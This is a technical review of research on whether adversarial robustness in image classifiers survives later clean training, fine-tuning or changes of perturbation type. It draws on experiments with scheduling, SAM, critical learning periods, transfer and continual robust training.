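On aircraft at 4/255, the schedule raised Swin's clean accuracy from 7.70% to 73.80% and its robust accuracy from 4.80% to 32.00%. Across six pretrained networks and five datasets, it always improved clean accuracy and expected robustness, the average accuracy over all budgets up to the maximum. But at 4/255, the fixed budget gave higher robust accuracy in nine of the 30 network-dataset pairs, mostly where the network had learned the task even with the fixed budget.

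Raising the perturbation budget gradually was important. When Ngnawé and colleagues switched straight from zero to the full budget, accuracy collapsed and didn't recover unless the switch came early. Gupta and colleagues also switched abruptly, but saw no such failure on CIFAR, so late adversarial training doesn't always cause it. The aircraft and car datasets have many similar classes and few images of each, which may make a sudden switch more likely to fail.

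### What late-only success leaves open

These experiments show that early perturbations are often unnecessary for a robust final network. But adversarial and clean training have different objectives, and one may determine the weights much more tightly than the other, so the results don't imply that late training overrides earlier training in general, or that clean training would erase early robustness.

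The two-weight model from the previous section shows that the success of late-only adversarial training can't establish whether robustness lasts once the perturbations stop. Late-only training succeeds completely in this model, with or without weight decay, because adversarial training at the end takes the weights to the same robust solution whatever clean training did first. When adversarial training comes first, the robustness lasts without weight decay but disappears with weight decay.

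Zhou and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), the main subject of their paper. SAM perturbs the network's weights instead of its inputs and minimises the worst loss within a small radius ρ of the current weights. This favours flat minima, around which the loss rises slowly. A few epochs of SAM at the end of a run gave nearly the same flatness and test accuracy as using SAM throughout.

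To explain this, they derive a condition that a minimum must meet if SAM is to settle there, and compare it with a known condition for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary method:

$$\text{SGD:}\;\; \lVert H\rVert_F^2\le\frac{B}{\eta^2\gamma} \qquad\quad \text{SAM:}\;\; \lVert H\rVert_F^2\left(1+\frac{\rho^2\gamma}{B}\lVert H\rVert_F^2\right)\le\frac{B}{\eta^2\gamma}$$

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, so its size measures sharpness. B is the batch size, η is the learning rate and γ describes the noise in the gradients. SGD tends to settle at minima close to its sharpness limit, which are too sharp for SAM, so switching to SAM quickly moves the weights somewhere flatter. Every minimum that meets SAM's condition also meets SGD's, so the theory explains why late SAM works but gives no reason for SGD to leave a flat minimum once SAM stops.

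When Zhou and colleagues switched from SAM to SGD partway through training, SGD moved away from the solution SAM had found. Most of SAM's benefit was gone by the end, even when SAM had covered 80% of training. Using a larger perturbation radius ρ in the early phase did not significantly change test accuracy after the switch. In small networks trained with full-batch gradient descent at a constant learning rate η of 0.01, sharpness rose rapidly after SAM stopped, however late the switch came, and then hovered around 2/η, or 200. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't account for what happens after early SAM.

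They conjecture that the method used late in training generally matters more for the final network, and they present their adversarial training result as an extension of this idea. For adversarial training, though, they report only the switch from clean to perturbed images. The SAM result makes it more plausible that robustness would be lost after the reverse switch, but it can't replace that experiment, because gradient descent itself tends to increase sharpness and it's unclear whether clean training reduces robustness as consistently. Some methods used early in training, such as weight decay, can also have effects that last after they stop.

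### Perturbations first, clean training afterwards

In the closest available experiment, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a robust ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10, and the network lost only about one point of robust accuracy. This resembles switching to clean training near the end of a long run, because they had adversarially trained the network for up to 110 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001, and began fine-tuning at 0.001.

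The clean phase was very mild, though. The learning rate summed over the epochs gives a rough measure of how far training can move the weights. Five epochs at 0.001 and five at 0.0001 add up to 0.0055, about one eighteenth of a single epoch at 0.1. Gupta and colleagues found that it was hard for networks to gain robustness after the learning rate had dropped, and a low rate might also keep them from losing it.

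The fall of about one point is also hard to attribute to clean training. Zhu and colleagues started from the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test images, so some decline was likely regardless of how training continued. Ten more epochs of adversarial training might have lowered robust accuracy too, because adversarially trained networks overfit strongly late in training. Without that comparison, the drop could overstate the damage from removing the perturbations.

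Ngnawé and colleagues fine-tuned networks that were already robust. Epsilon-scheduling gives such a network a clean phase between two periods of adversarial training. On aircraft, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, a robust ConvNeXt, a type of convolutional network, ended with 49.70% robust accuracy under the schedule and 62.00% with a fixed budget. On everyday objects, the figures were almost equal, at 66.89% and 67.11%. The clean phase may have removed robustness that the later perturbations didn't fully restore. But the scheduled network also trained at the full budget for only the last quarter of the run, which could explain the gap by itself.

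A direct test would start from one adversarially trained checkpoint and continue it in two ways, with the perturbations on and with them off. Both branches should use the same batches, learning rates and weight decay. After s further epochs, the loss due to removing the perturbations is:

$$\Delta(s)=A_{\text{on}}(s)-A_{\text{off}}(s)$$

A_on and A_off are the robust accuracies of the two branches under the same attack. A third network, trained only on clean images, would provide the baseline for measuring retention. The clean phase should be the same length for every switching point, because otherwise an earlier switch would also give robustness more time to decay.

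The experiment would need at least two learning rates, one close to the final rate of the usual schedule and one much higher. If robustness survives at 0.001 but disappears at 0.1, it depends on the weights staying close to the robust checkpoint. If robustness levels off above the clean-only baseline at both rates, and stays there long after the clean loss has settled, the early perturbations have had a lasting effect. No published curve seems to distinguish these outcomes for a deep image classifier with all its weights trainable.

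## Other temporary training pressures whose effects last

Researchers have also run switch experiments with training pressures other than adversarial perturbations. Some effects lasted long after the pressure stopped and others faded, which gives some idea of what to expect for robustness.

A comment on the 2022 post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* gives a simple example. The commenter trained a two-layer network, 500 neurons wide, on toy data and looked at its decision boundary, the line where its predicted class changes. For about the first 100 steps, the loss included an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights and so pushes many of them toward zero. The commenter then removed the penalty. The network ended up with a different boundary from one that never had the penalty, and this boundary lasted for at least 5,000 more steps.

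This demonstration is informal. The comment shows pictures of the boundaries but doesn't report a measure of how much they differ, any repeats from other starting weights, the learning rate, or the loss at the switch. Also, 5,000 steps are too few to show that the change is permanent, because a drift as slow as the one weight decay caused in the two-weight model could still remove it later.

### Weight decay and data augmentation

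Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, tested this much more carefully with two common methods for improving accuracy on new pictures, weight decay and data augmentation with random crops and mirror images. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and repeated each experiment five times. They applied one method only early, only late, in a 50-epoch window or throughout, and kept the other on for the whole run.

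A ResNet-18 trained with weight decay for only the first 100 epochs finished with a test error of around 5%, the same as with weight decay throughout. When weight decay started at epoch 50 and continued to the end, the error was about 7%, and starting even later brought no benefit. Adversarial training shows the reverse pattern, with perturbations in the later part of a run usually being enough. Timing mattered less for data augmentation, where a 50-epoch window helped about equally at any point in training.

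The learning rate could explain part of the result for weight decay. The rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3% every epoch, so early windows account for much more of the learning rate summed over the run. The last column below gives each window's share of that sum.

| Epochs with weight decay | Gain in test accuracy over no weight decay | Share of summed learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 1.92 points | 78% |
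| 25–75 | 1.39 points | 37% |
| 50–100 | 0.24 points | 17% |

About 95% of the learning rate, summed over training, came before epoch 100, so the network had little opportunity afterwards to lose what it had gained. Golatkar and colleagues argue that the network could still change, because the size of its weights changed considerably after weight decay stopped. But this network used batch normalisation, which makes its output insensitive to the overall size of the weights, so they could grow without much change in what the network computes. The results were similar without batch normalisation, and also with a learning rate that fell in steps. A run at a constant learning rate of 0.001 was inconclusive, because its test error was almost twice as high.

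Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, offer a theory of how a penalty can have a lasting effect. It applies to models that multiply weights together, as the layers of a network do. In the simplest case, the model has a coefficient x = mw, the product of two weights, and weight decay adds (α/2)(m² + w²) to the loss f(x). With very small gradient steps, the weights obey:

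$$m(t)^2-w(t)^2=\left(m(0)^2-w(0)^2\right)\exp\left(-2\int_0^t\alpha(s)\,ds\right)$$

The loss f depends only on the product mw, and its gradient never changes the difference m² − w². Weight decay shrinks this difference, and nothing restores it once weight decay stops. The difference matters because it affects how fast the coefficient can learn:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-f'(x)\sqrt{(m^2-w^2)^2+4x^2}$$

Suppose weight decay has reduced the difference from 1 to 0.01. A coefficient at zero then moves a hundred times more slowly than before, while a coefficient at 1 moves at nearly the same speed. Later training therefore favours solutions with only a few large coefficients, even though the penalty is gone. In the two-weight model, which doesn't multiply weights together, a past penalty can change the weights' values but not how they respond to later training.

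Jacobs and colleagues tested the idea on larger models. In a matrix problem with a sparse correct answer, the model recovered that answer after weight decay stopped. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet for 300 epochs and turned off weight decay halfway through. It was over one percentage point more accurate than similarly sparse networks with constant weight decay. But the transformer's sparsity kept changing after the switch, so the lasting effect in the simple model seems to carry over only approximately.

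### Blurred pictures early in training

Temporary changes to the training images can also do lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which blurred the fine detail. They trained a network on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on the normal images for 160 more. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final network was much less accurate, with up to three times the error of a network trained only on normal images.

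They call this early phase a critical period, by analogy with animals whose sight never fully recovers if an eye is covered when they are young. Blurring the training images for 40 epochs did the most harm when the blurring began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began late in training.

Networks that first trained on upside-down pictures or with swapped class labels soon recovered, unlike those that first trained on blurred pictures for a long time. Replacing the pictures with white noise did less harm than blurring them, although the noise contained no information about them. Achille and colleagues suggest that blurred pictures teach the network that there is no fine detail to find. They also estimated how strongly the network's output depended on the weights in each layer. After a long period of blur, it depended mostly on the later layers, and it still depended less on the middle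 layers after training switched to sharp pictures.

Robustness could last for a similar reason. If adversarial training keeps a network from learning fragile patterns, the network might not learn them during later clean training either, just as the network trained first on blurred pictures did not learn to make full use of fine detail when later trained on sharp ones. But this is only an analogy, since blur removes information from the pictures, whereas adversarial perturbations make some of it unreliable.

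The damage also depends heavily on the learning rate. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect with a ResNet-18 and a similar blur. The learning rate again started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, so a network that saw blurred pictures for 140 epochs began training on clear ones at a rate of about 0.0014. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at the switch, most of the damage disappeared. Training first on 1,000 pictures and then on the full dataset normally lowers the final accuracy too, but resetting the learning rate completely prevented this drop.

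Restarting at a higher learning rate consistently gave better recovery. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs was worse than leaving the schedule alone, because the scheduled rate was still above 0.001. This adds to the suspicion that the low learning rate helped preserve robustness when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned on clean images.

A falling learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found a critical period at a constant rate, although it was longer. Resetting the rate may also leave some effects in place. When Pawlak corrupted the pictures of only some classes, the final network often mistook pictures from the other classes for members of the corrupted classes, even though its overall accuracy was high.

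### When later training has many solutions

A higher learning rate may not erase an effect of earlier training. As in the two-weight model, the effect can remain if many solutions fit the later data. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023) show in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* how much whether the effect remains depends on the amount of later data.

Their networks had to fill in the missing entries of a 100 × 100 table of numbers. They first trained on a table of rank 10, meaning that ten underlying patterns generate all its entries, and then on a simpler table of rank 5. The second phase lasted 30,000 epochs, and the learning rate stayed at 0.2 throughout.

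With 2,000 of the 10,000 entries visible, a three-layer network that had trained for a long time on the first table never learned the simple rank-5 solution to the second. It fitted the visible entries with a more complicated solution and predicted the missing ones less accurately. With 3,000 or 4,000 visible entries, the earlier training did not affect the final error. Many tables fit a small number of entries, so the network's starting point can determine which one it learns.

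Depth mattered as well. A one-layer network showed no effect of the first table, and deeper networks showed larger effects. Kleinman and colleagues explain this with a known result about the strength σ of each pattern that a D-layer linear network has learned. For a given gradient, σ changes at a speed proportional to:

$$D\,\sigma^{\,2-2/D}$$

With one layer, a pattern's strength σ doesn't affect how fast it changes, but with three layers, a pattern with strength 0.01 changes about 460 times more slowly than one with strength 1. Weak patterns are therefore slow to grow, and unwanted ones become slower to remove as they shrink. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports that, in nonlinear networks, temporarily blurring one of two input images also did more lasting damage to deeper networks.

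Earlier training can still affect a network's answers when it has little remaining effect on accuracy. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained five pairs of initially identical small networks on handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0–4 and then 5–9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same pictures in the same order. After 50,000 updates of this shared training, the average accuracy gap within pairs was 0.18 percentage points, but the two networks still gave different answers to about 3% of the test pictures.

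Mutlu also compared the networks' internal features, using a score that is zero when the features match apart from rotation and overall scale. The average score was 0.153 after 10,000 updates and 0.190 after 50,000, so the difference did not shrink with further training. Training used a fairly high learning rate of 0.05 and no weight decay. But small differences between networks can grow during training, so the order of the digits may not explain the result. Comparing pairs of networks that differed only in the order of a few early pictures would help test this.

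A robust network usually still makes many mistakes on clean pictures when clean training begins, so the later training may change it more. Experimenters could easily record the clean training loss at the switch, which would help show how strong the pressure to change is.

### When later training opposes the earlier effect

The later objective may also work directly against the earlier one. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, describes a temporary penalty whose effect mostly faded. The penalty comes from research on flat minima. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) used it to test whether networks need flatness to perform well on new data. The method discourages flatness by rewarding the network for increasing a rough measure of sharpness:

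$$B=\lVert W\rVert_F^2\,\lVert h\rVert_2^2\left(1-\lVert p\rVert_2^2\right)$$

W denotes the final layer's weights, h its input features, and p the network's class probabilities. With ten classes, the last factor is 0.9 when the network gives them equal probability and zero when it is certain of one. The reward therefore encourages uncertain predictions, while the ordinary cross-entropy loss encourages confident, correct ones.

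In five CIFAR-10 runs, networks with the penalty were on average 10.61 percentage points less accurate than matching networks without it. After Opazo removed the penalty, their accuracy rose by an average of 11.90 points, with gains ranging from 8.48 to 17.11 points across runs. This suggests nearly full recovery, although the networks without the penalty may also have improved over the same period.

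Opazo also changed the optimiser settings on a schedule when the penalty stopped, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from removing the penalty. A run that made the same changes but kept the penalty would separate the two effects. It is also unclear whether the penalty worked by reducing flatness. Opazo shows that adding the same numbers to every class's final-layer weights can make B arbitrarily large while leaving all predictions unchanged.

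An effect of earlier training can last even when the later objective opposes it. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from random weights, and others had first trained on ordinary text. Training on text helped when little Python was available. For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it helped as much as adding about a thousand times that amount of Python. But small models with plenty of Python did worse if they had trained on text first.

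Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the weights seem to have become too rigid to adapt fully. The small pretrained models didn't catch up even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a model of their size normally needs to come within 1% of its best loss. The final objective measured what they were doing badly, so there was still loss to reduce and continued pressure to reduce it.

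Better training settings might have solved the problem, though. Hernandez and colleagues took their settings from earlier work on training from random weights and tried other learning rates only for larger models with little data. They acknowledge that more tuning might let the small models recover and that large models might behave differently. *Uncovering Neural Scaling Laws in Molecular Representation Learning* (2023) also suggests that ossification explains why pretraining helps models of molecules less as the amount of later data grows. This is weaker evidence, because the advantage would also shrink if models with and without pretraining were approaching the same performance.

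Clean training seems to oppose robustness less directly than the cross-entropy loss opposed Opazo's penalty, because it rewards fragile patterns without necessarily penalising robust ones. A robust network could keep its features and add fragile ones, which would lower its robust accuracy without removing everything it had learned from adversarial training. If so, a short period of adversarial training should restore its robustness much faster than the same training would produce it in a network that was never robust.

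## Adapting robust pretrained models to new tasks

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation, so many people will download a robust network and fine-tune it on clean pictures for their own task. The new task has its own classes, so the network needs a new last layer, which usually starts from random weights. Linear probing trains only that layer, full fine-tuning trains every weight, and parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains the new layer and a small number of other weights, often less than 4% of the original total.

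A robust pretrained network can be useful even to people who don't expect attacks. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, adapted robust and ordinary ImageNet classifiers to 12 other image tasks. With linear probing, the best robust network had higher average clean accuracy than the ordinary one on all 12, including 95.50% against 81.29% on CIFAR-10. With full fine-tuning, the robust network was ahead on nine tasks, level on one and slightly behind on two, and its lead on CIFAR-10 shrank to 98.70% against 97.72%.

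These are clean accuracies, so they don't show whether any robustness survived. Some of the starting networks also weren't very robust, because Salman and colleagues chose whichever training budget gave the best clean accuracy on each task. Outside the two CIFAR datasets, the best budgets tended to be about ten times smaller.

### What a robust network keeps

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) took two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet, and attacked them after adapting them to new tasks. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of scenery and buildings). They adapted the networks by linear probing, by full fine-tuning, and by linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Each table cell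 gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Original data and new task | Last layer only | All layers | Last layer, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | 70.9% / 42.2% | 94.2% / 3.9% | 93.9% / 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST | 84% / 56.2% | 95.1% / 40% | 95% / 36% |
| CIFAR-100 to Intel Image | 78.5% / 56.8% | 90.1% / 7.5% | 89.2% / 27.1% |
| ImageNet to CIFAR-10 | 92.4% / 15.8% | 98.6% / 38.4% | 98.5% / 44.5% |
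| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | 87.2% / 0% | 95.7% / 63.5% | 95.6% / 73.9% |
| ImageNet to Intel Image | 91.2% / 85.3% | 93.9% / 85.8% | 93.9% / 85.9% |

Full fine-tuning of the CIFAR-100 network on CIFAR-10 left only 9% of the robust accuracy that frozen features gave. Shafahi and colleagues likewise saw a near-total loss in the same transfer when their feature penalty was close to zero.

The ImageNet network shows the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, where full fine-tuning gave much higher robust accuracy than linear probing. Nern and colleagues explain the difference with an adversarial sensitivity score, which is the average distance an attack can move a picture's features. For the ImageNet network, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet and 2.75 on Intel Image, but 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The last two datasets contain tiny pictures, which the researchers enlarged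 to 256 × 256 pixels, so they looked quite unlike ImageNet photographs. The network's features were never robust on such pictures, so freezing them preserved very little robustness. Full fine-tuning on clean Fashion-MNIST reduced the score from 53.2 to 9.0, so clean training can also make features less sensitive.

It is hard to tell how much of the 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST comes from the original adversarial training without a baseline, such as an ordinary ImageNet network fine-tuned in the same way on the same enlarged pictures. Nern and colleagues used an attack that maximised cross-entropy to measure how much the loss rose. If they measured robust accuracy the same way, very confident predictions after full fine-tuning could also have inflated some of these figures.

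For linear probing, they prove a condition under which a perturbation δ cannot change the answer:

$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y-z_j}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

Here g(x) is the picture's feature vector, z_j is the logit for class j, W_j is the last layer's weight vector for that class, and y is the class the network picks for the clean picture. To change the answer to j, the perturbation has to close the gap z_y − z_j. Moving the features by a distance r shrinks this gap by at most r‖W_y − W_j‖, so a small enough movement can't change the answer.

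In the transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, 13.4% of the test images met the condition, and all of them withstood the attack. Robust accuracy was 42.2%, so the condition misses most of the images that the network classified correctly under attack. Checking the condition on a real network also requires knowing the largest possible feature movement, and an attack can only find a lower bound on that.

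Linear probing keeps the features fixed, so it changes only the right side of the condition, while full fine-tuning changes both sides. This may be why the sensitivity score before transfer didn't predict robustness after full fine-tuning in these experiments.

*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion for a simplified model like the one in Allen-Zhu and Li's proofs. If adversarial pretraining leaves every neuron detecting a single pattern, a last layer trained on clean data inherits the robustness. This result also assumes the earlier weights stay fixed.

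### Robustness that rises and falls in ordinary networks

The most detailed record of robustness during fine-tuning comes from networks that weren't robust to begin with. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 231 models using seven methods and six datasets. Every run started from the same vision transformer, trained in the ordinary way on 14 million ImageNet pictures. The researchers used five datasets for adversarial attacks and the sixth to test the models on pictures in unfamiliar styles.

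The models were attacked with 15 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255, an eighth of the CIFAR-10 standard. The attack was repeated every 50 training steps for the first 700 steps. On Caltech256, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps for most methods. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% around step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Across the datasets and methods, robust accuracy peaked within the first three epochs.

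The early rise is partly unavoidable. A network with a random last layer gets almost every picture wrong, so its robust accuracy starts near zero and can rise as it learns the classes. Li and colleagues attribute the later fall to the network's increasing use of non-robust features. That is plausible, but the fall doesn't measure how well robustness from adversarial training lasts, because the starting networks hadn't been adversarially trained. Li and colleagues leave tests of adversarially trained starting networks to future work.

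For each method, the comparison used only the checkpoints that no other checkpoint beat on both clean and robust accuracy. Joining these points gives a curve, and a larger area under it means that the method offered a better combination of the two accuracies at some point in training.

| Method | What it trains besides the last layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | Birds | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
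| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapter | Small added modules | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | Compressed added modules | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| IA3 | Factors that rescale internal values | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
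| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

BitFit did best on the CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. In the paper's text, Compacter's lead over the average method is 57.5% on Caltech256 and 24% on dogs, but the areas in its table show these two figures reversed. The text also describes full fine-tuning as poor on every dataset, although full fine-tuning beat Adapter and LoRA on Caltech256.

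This ranking is a poor guide to choosing a fine-tuning method for a robust network. Linear probing had the smallest area on three of the five datasets, but it preserved by far the most robustness for the robust CIFAR-100 network of Nern and colleagues. Linear probing freezes the features, so it keeps whatever robustness they have on the new images, and an ordinary network's features have very little. A comparison of BitFit, LoRA and Compacter starting from a robust network would be more useful, since these methods might recover clean accuracy while changing the features less than full fine-tuning does.

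Robust accuracy on Caltech256 peaked before training ended, so testing only the final model would have missed the peak. Accuracy on pictures in unfamiliar styles instead levelled off after its initial rise, so measuring it can't replace an adversarial test.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models*, John and Behmanush (2026) also started from ordinary networks, fine-tuning three ImageNet classifiers on clean MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (pictures of house numbers) for up to 60 epochs. They then attacked the resulting models with random noise, a single gradient step and PGD, at budgets from 0.001 to 0.5. Their ResNet50 scored 92.44% on clean CIFAR-10 and between 23.20% and 49.39% under PGD, depending on the budget.

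These figures don't look like reliable measurements of robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn every picture the same grey, which would leave any classifier guessing. Yet the lowest PGD score for their MobileNet on MNIST was 69.62%. The ResNet50 also never scored above 51.15% on CIFAR-10 with random noise, even at a noise level of 0.001, which is smaller than the smallest step in an 8-bit image and should hardly matter. Some other difference between the clean and attacked tests may have lowered the scores. Even with sound attacks, the experiment couldn't measure how well robustness lasts, because none of the networks started out robust.

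### Reusing robust encoders

A different approach is to do the adversarial training once and then leave the robust weights unchanged. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) propose such a defence, ZePAD, in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. It protects pre-trained encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into features for a separate classifier. Many public encoders learned from unlabelled pictures, and an attacker who downloads one can look for a perturbation that will disrupt whatever classifier someone builds on it.

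ZePAD combines three encoders. Two are public encoders with different pretraining methods, which the defender fine-tunes on adversarial pictures. The tuning loss also encourages adversarial pictures to keep the same distances between their features as the clean originals. The defender trains the third encoder on clean pictures only. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD weights the three answers by confidence. If m_i is the highest probability that classifier i gives to any class, its weight is:

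$$w_i=\frac{c_i}{c_1+c_2+c_3},\qquad c_i=m_i\,e^{3(m_i-0.5)}$$

If one classifier gives its top class a probability of 0.9 and the other two give theirs 0.5, the first gets about 75% of the weight. Lei and colleagues expect the clean encoder to be the most confident on ordinary pictures and the other two encoders to be more confident on attacked ones.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the public encoder's pretraining method and data. The attack, AdvEncoder, adds the same perturbation, of up to 10/255, to every picture. The table shows robust accuracy averaged over 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. The middle column shows how well robustness carries over to a new task, because the adversarial tuning used CIFAR-10 rather than pictures from that task.

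| New task | No defence | Adversarial tuning on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial tuning on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL10, everyday objects | 52.03% | 73.19% | 73.13% |
| Animals10 | 54.22% | 73.94% | 88.46% |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 17.22% | 55.00% | 74.93% |
| ImageNet20 | 33.15% | 51.34% | 62.48% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 13.11% | 59.47% | 86.97% |

One round of adversarial tuning helped on all five new tasks, though tuning on the task itself helped much more on four of them. Clean accuracy also rose on average in the reuse tests, for example from 66.41% to 77.12% on SVHN.

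The robustness here is "persistent" in the sense that one round of adversarial tuning serves several tasks, but the results don't show that robust weights can withstand further clean training. Much of the protection may come from using encoders that the attacker didn't target. In one test on Animals10, the undefended encoder scored 35.46% under attack and the full defence scored 74.71%. Combining the three encoders without adversarial tuning scored 59.40%, which accounts for about 60% of the improvement.

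An attack that uses one perturbation for all pictures is also much weaker than PGD, which computes a new one for each picture. A stricter test would attack ZePAD's combined output and try to make the clean encoder produce wrong predictions with high confidence. Zhang and colleagues needed an adaptive attack to expose the weakness of a classifier that also combined several predictions.

### Replacing one perturbation with another

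Adversarial training sometimes continues with a different kind of perturbation after the original ones stop. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study defenders who learn of new attacks over time and fine-tune an already robust network on each one. They first trained a CIFAR-10 network for 100 epochs on perturbations of Euclidean length at most 0.5. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each on perturbations that warp the image, ones that change each pixel by at most 8/255, and finally ones that shift the image's colours.

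They repeated the sequence with a penalty meant to preserve robustness. Each cell below gives robust accuracy without the penalty, then with it.

| Latest training perturbation | Euclidean attack | Warping attack | Per-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 69.7% / 69.84% | 2.08% / 48.23% | 28.41% / 34.00% |
| Warping | 45.45% / 62.22% | 54.5% / 61.5% | 6.09% / 21.4% |
| Per-pixel | 70.53% / 69.15% | 11.17% / 47.33% | 41.63% / 42.08% |
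| Colour | 66.47% / 61.58% | 3.93% / 25.77% | 29.6% / 27.43% |

Ten epochs of training with warping perturbations reduced accuracy under the Euclidean attack from 69.7% to 45.45%. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Ilyas and colleagues scored 0.0% at the same Euclidean budget, so the model kept about 65% of its advantage over that network, or 89% with the penalty. Ten epochs of clean training from the same checkpoint would show whether the warping perturbations caused any of this loss.

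Robustness to the Euclidean attack recovered fully during per-pixel training, even though that phase included no Euclidean perturbations. The two kinds of perturbation are similar enough that training on one helps with the other. Warping is less similar to both, and most of the robustness to it disappeared in the same ten epochs.

The penalty comes from a bound that Dai and colleagues adapted from Nern and colleagues. For two attacks that can turn a picture x into anything in the sets C₁(x) and C₂(x), the network's average losses under attack, 𝓛₁ and 𝓛₂, satisfy:

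$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\;\le\;\frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\right)+D$$

Here h(x) is the vector of logits, and M limits how fast the loss can change with the logits. The bound holds with high probability over a random sample of n pictures, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as n grows. An attack that moves the logits by a distance r can raise the loss by at most Mr above its clean value. The two losses under attack therefore differ by at most M times the sum of the two distances.

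The penalty term in the training loss is the average distance that the current attack can move the logits. It resembles the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues, but it compares clean and attacked pictures in the same network instead of comparing the network with an earlier version. Training therefore requires an attack, although a single gradient step is enough.

The bound applies to one network at one moment, so it doesn't guarantee that robustness will survive further training. During fine-tuning on a new attack alone, the penalty limits how far that attack moves the logits, but the distance an old attack moves them can still grow.

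After per-pixel training, accuracy under warping was 47.33% with the penalty and 11.17% without it. But the penalised network had scored 48.23% before it trained on warping, so it had apparently lost the gain from that training. The penalty seems to have made the network less sensitive to perturbations in general, rather than preserving what it learned from each one. After the colour phase, the penalised network was also less accurate than the unpenalised one under the Euclidean and per-pixel attacks.

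Keeping the old perturbations in the training mix worked better. When Dai and colleagues chose among all known attacks for each batch and kept the penalty, the final network scored 58.5% under warping and 36.39% under the per-pixel attack. Replacing the attack in the penalty with random noise during fine-tuning often lowered the share of images that withstood both the old and new attacks.

### Forgetting during adversarial training

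Adversarial training keeps replacing its examples, even when the kind of perturbation stays the same. In *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*, Wang and Ding (2025) tested whether networks forget the earlier examples. They divided training into five stages and saved adversarial images that the network classified correctly in each stage, so accuracy on each saved set started at 100%. They then tested the final network on these images.

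On CIFAR-10, when the change to each pixel was capped, the final network correctly classified 88.36% of the saved pictures from the first stage and 90.21% of those from the last. Averaged over all five stages, accuracy was 89.97% on CIFAR-10, 86.51% on CIFAR-100 and 75.62% on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

Part of the drop from 100% comes from how the pictures were chosen. A network's answers on borderline pictures fluctuate during training, so its accuracy on a set of pictures it once got right will almost always fall later. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was only about two points lower on pictures from the first stage than on those from the last, a small difference if forgetting builds up over time. The evidence of forgetting is stronger on TinyImageNet, where accuracy was 58.98% on pictures from the first stage and 75.83% on those from the last. Accuracy on saved pictures also doesn't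 measure how robust the final network is to new attacks.

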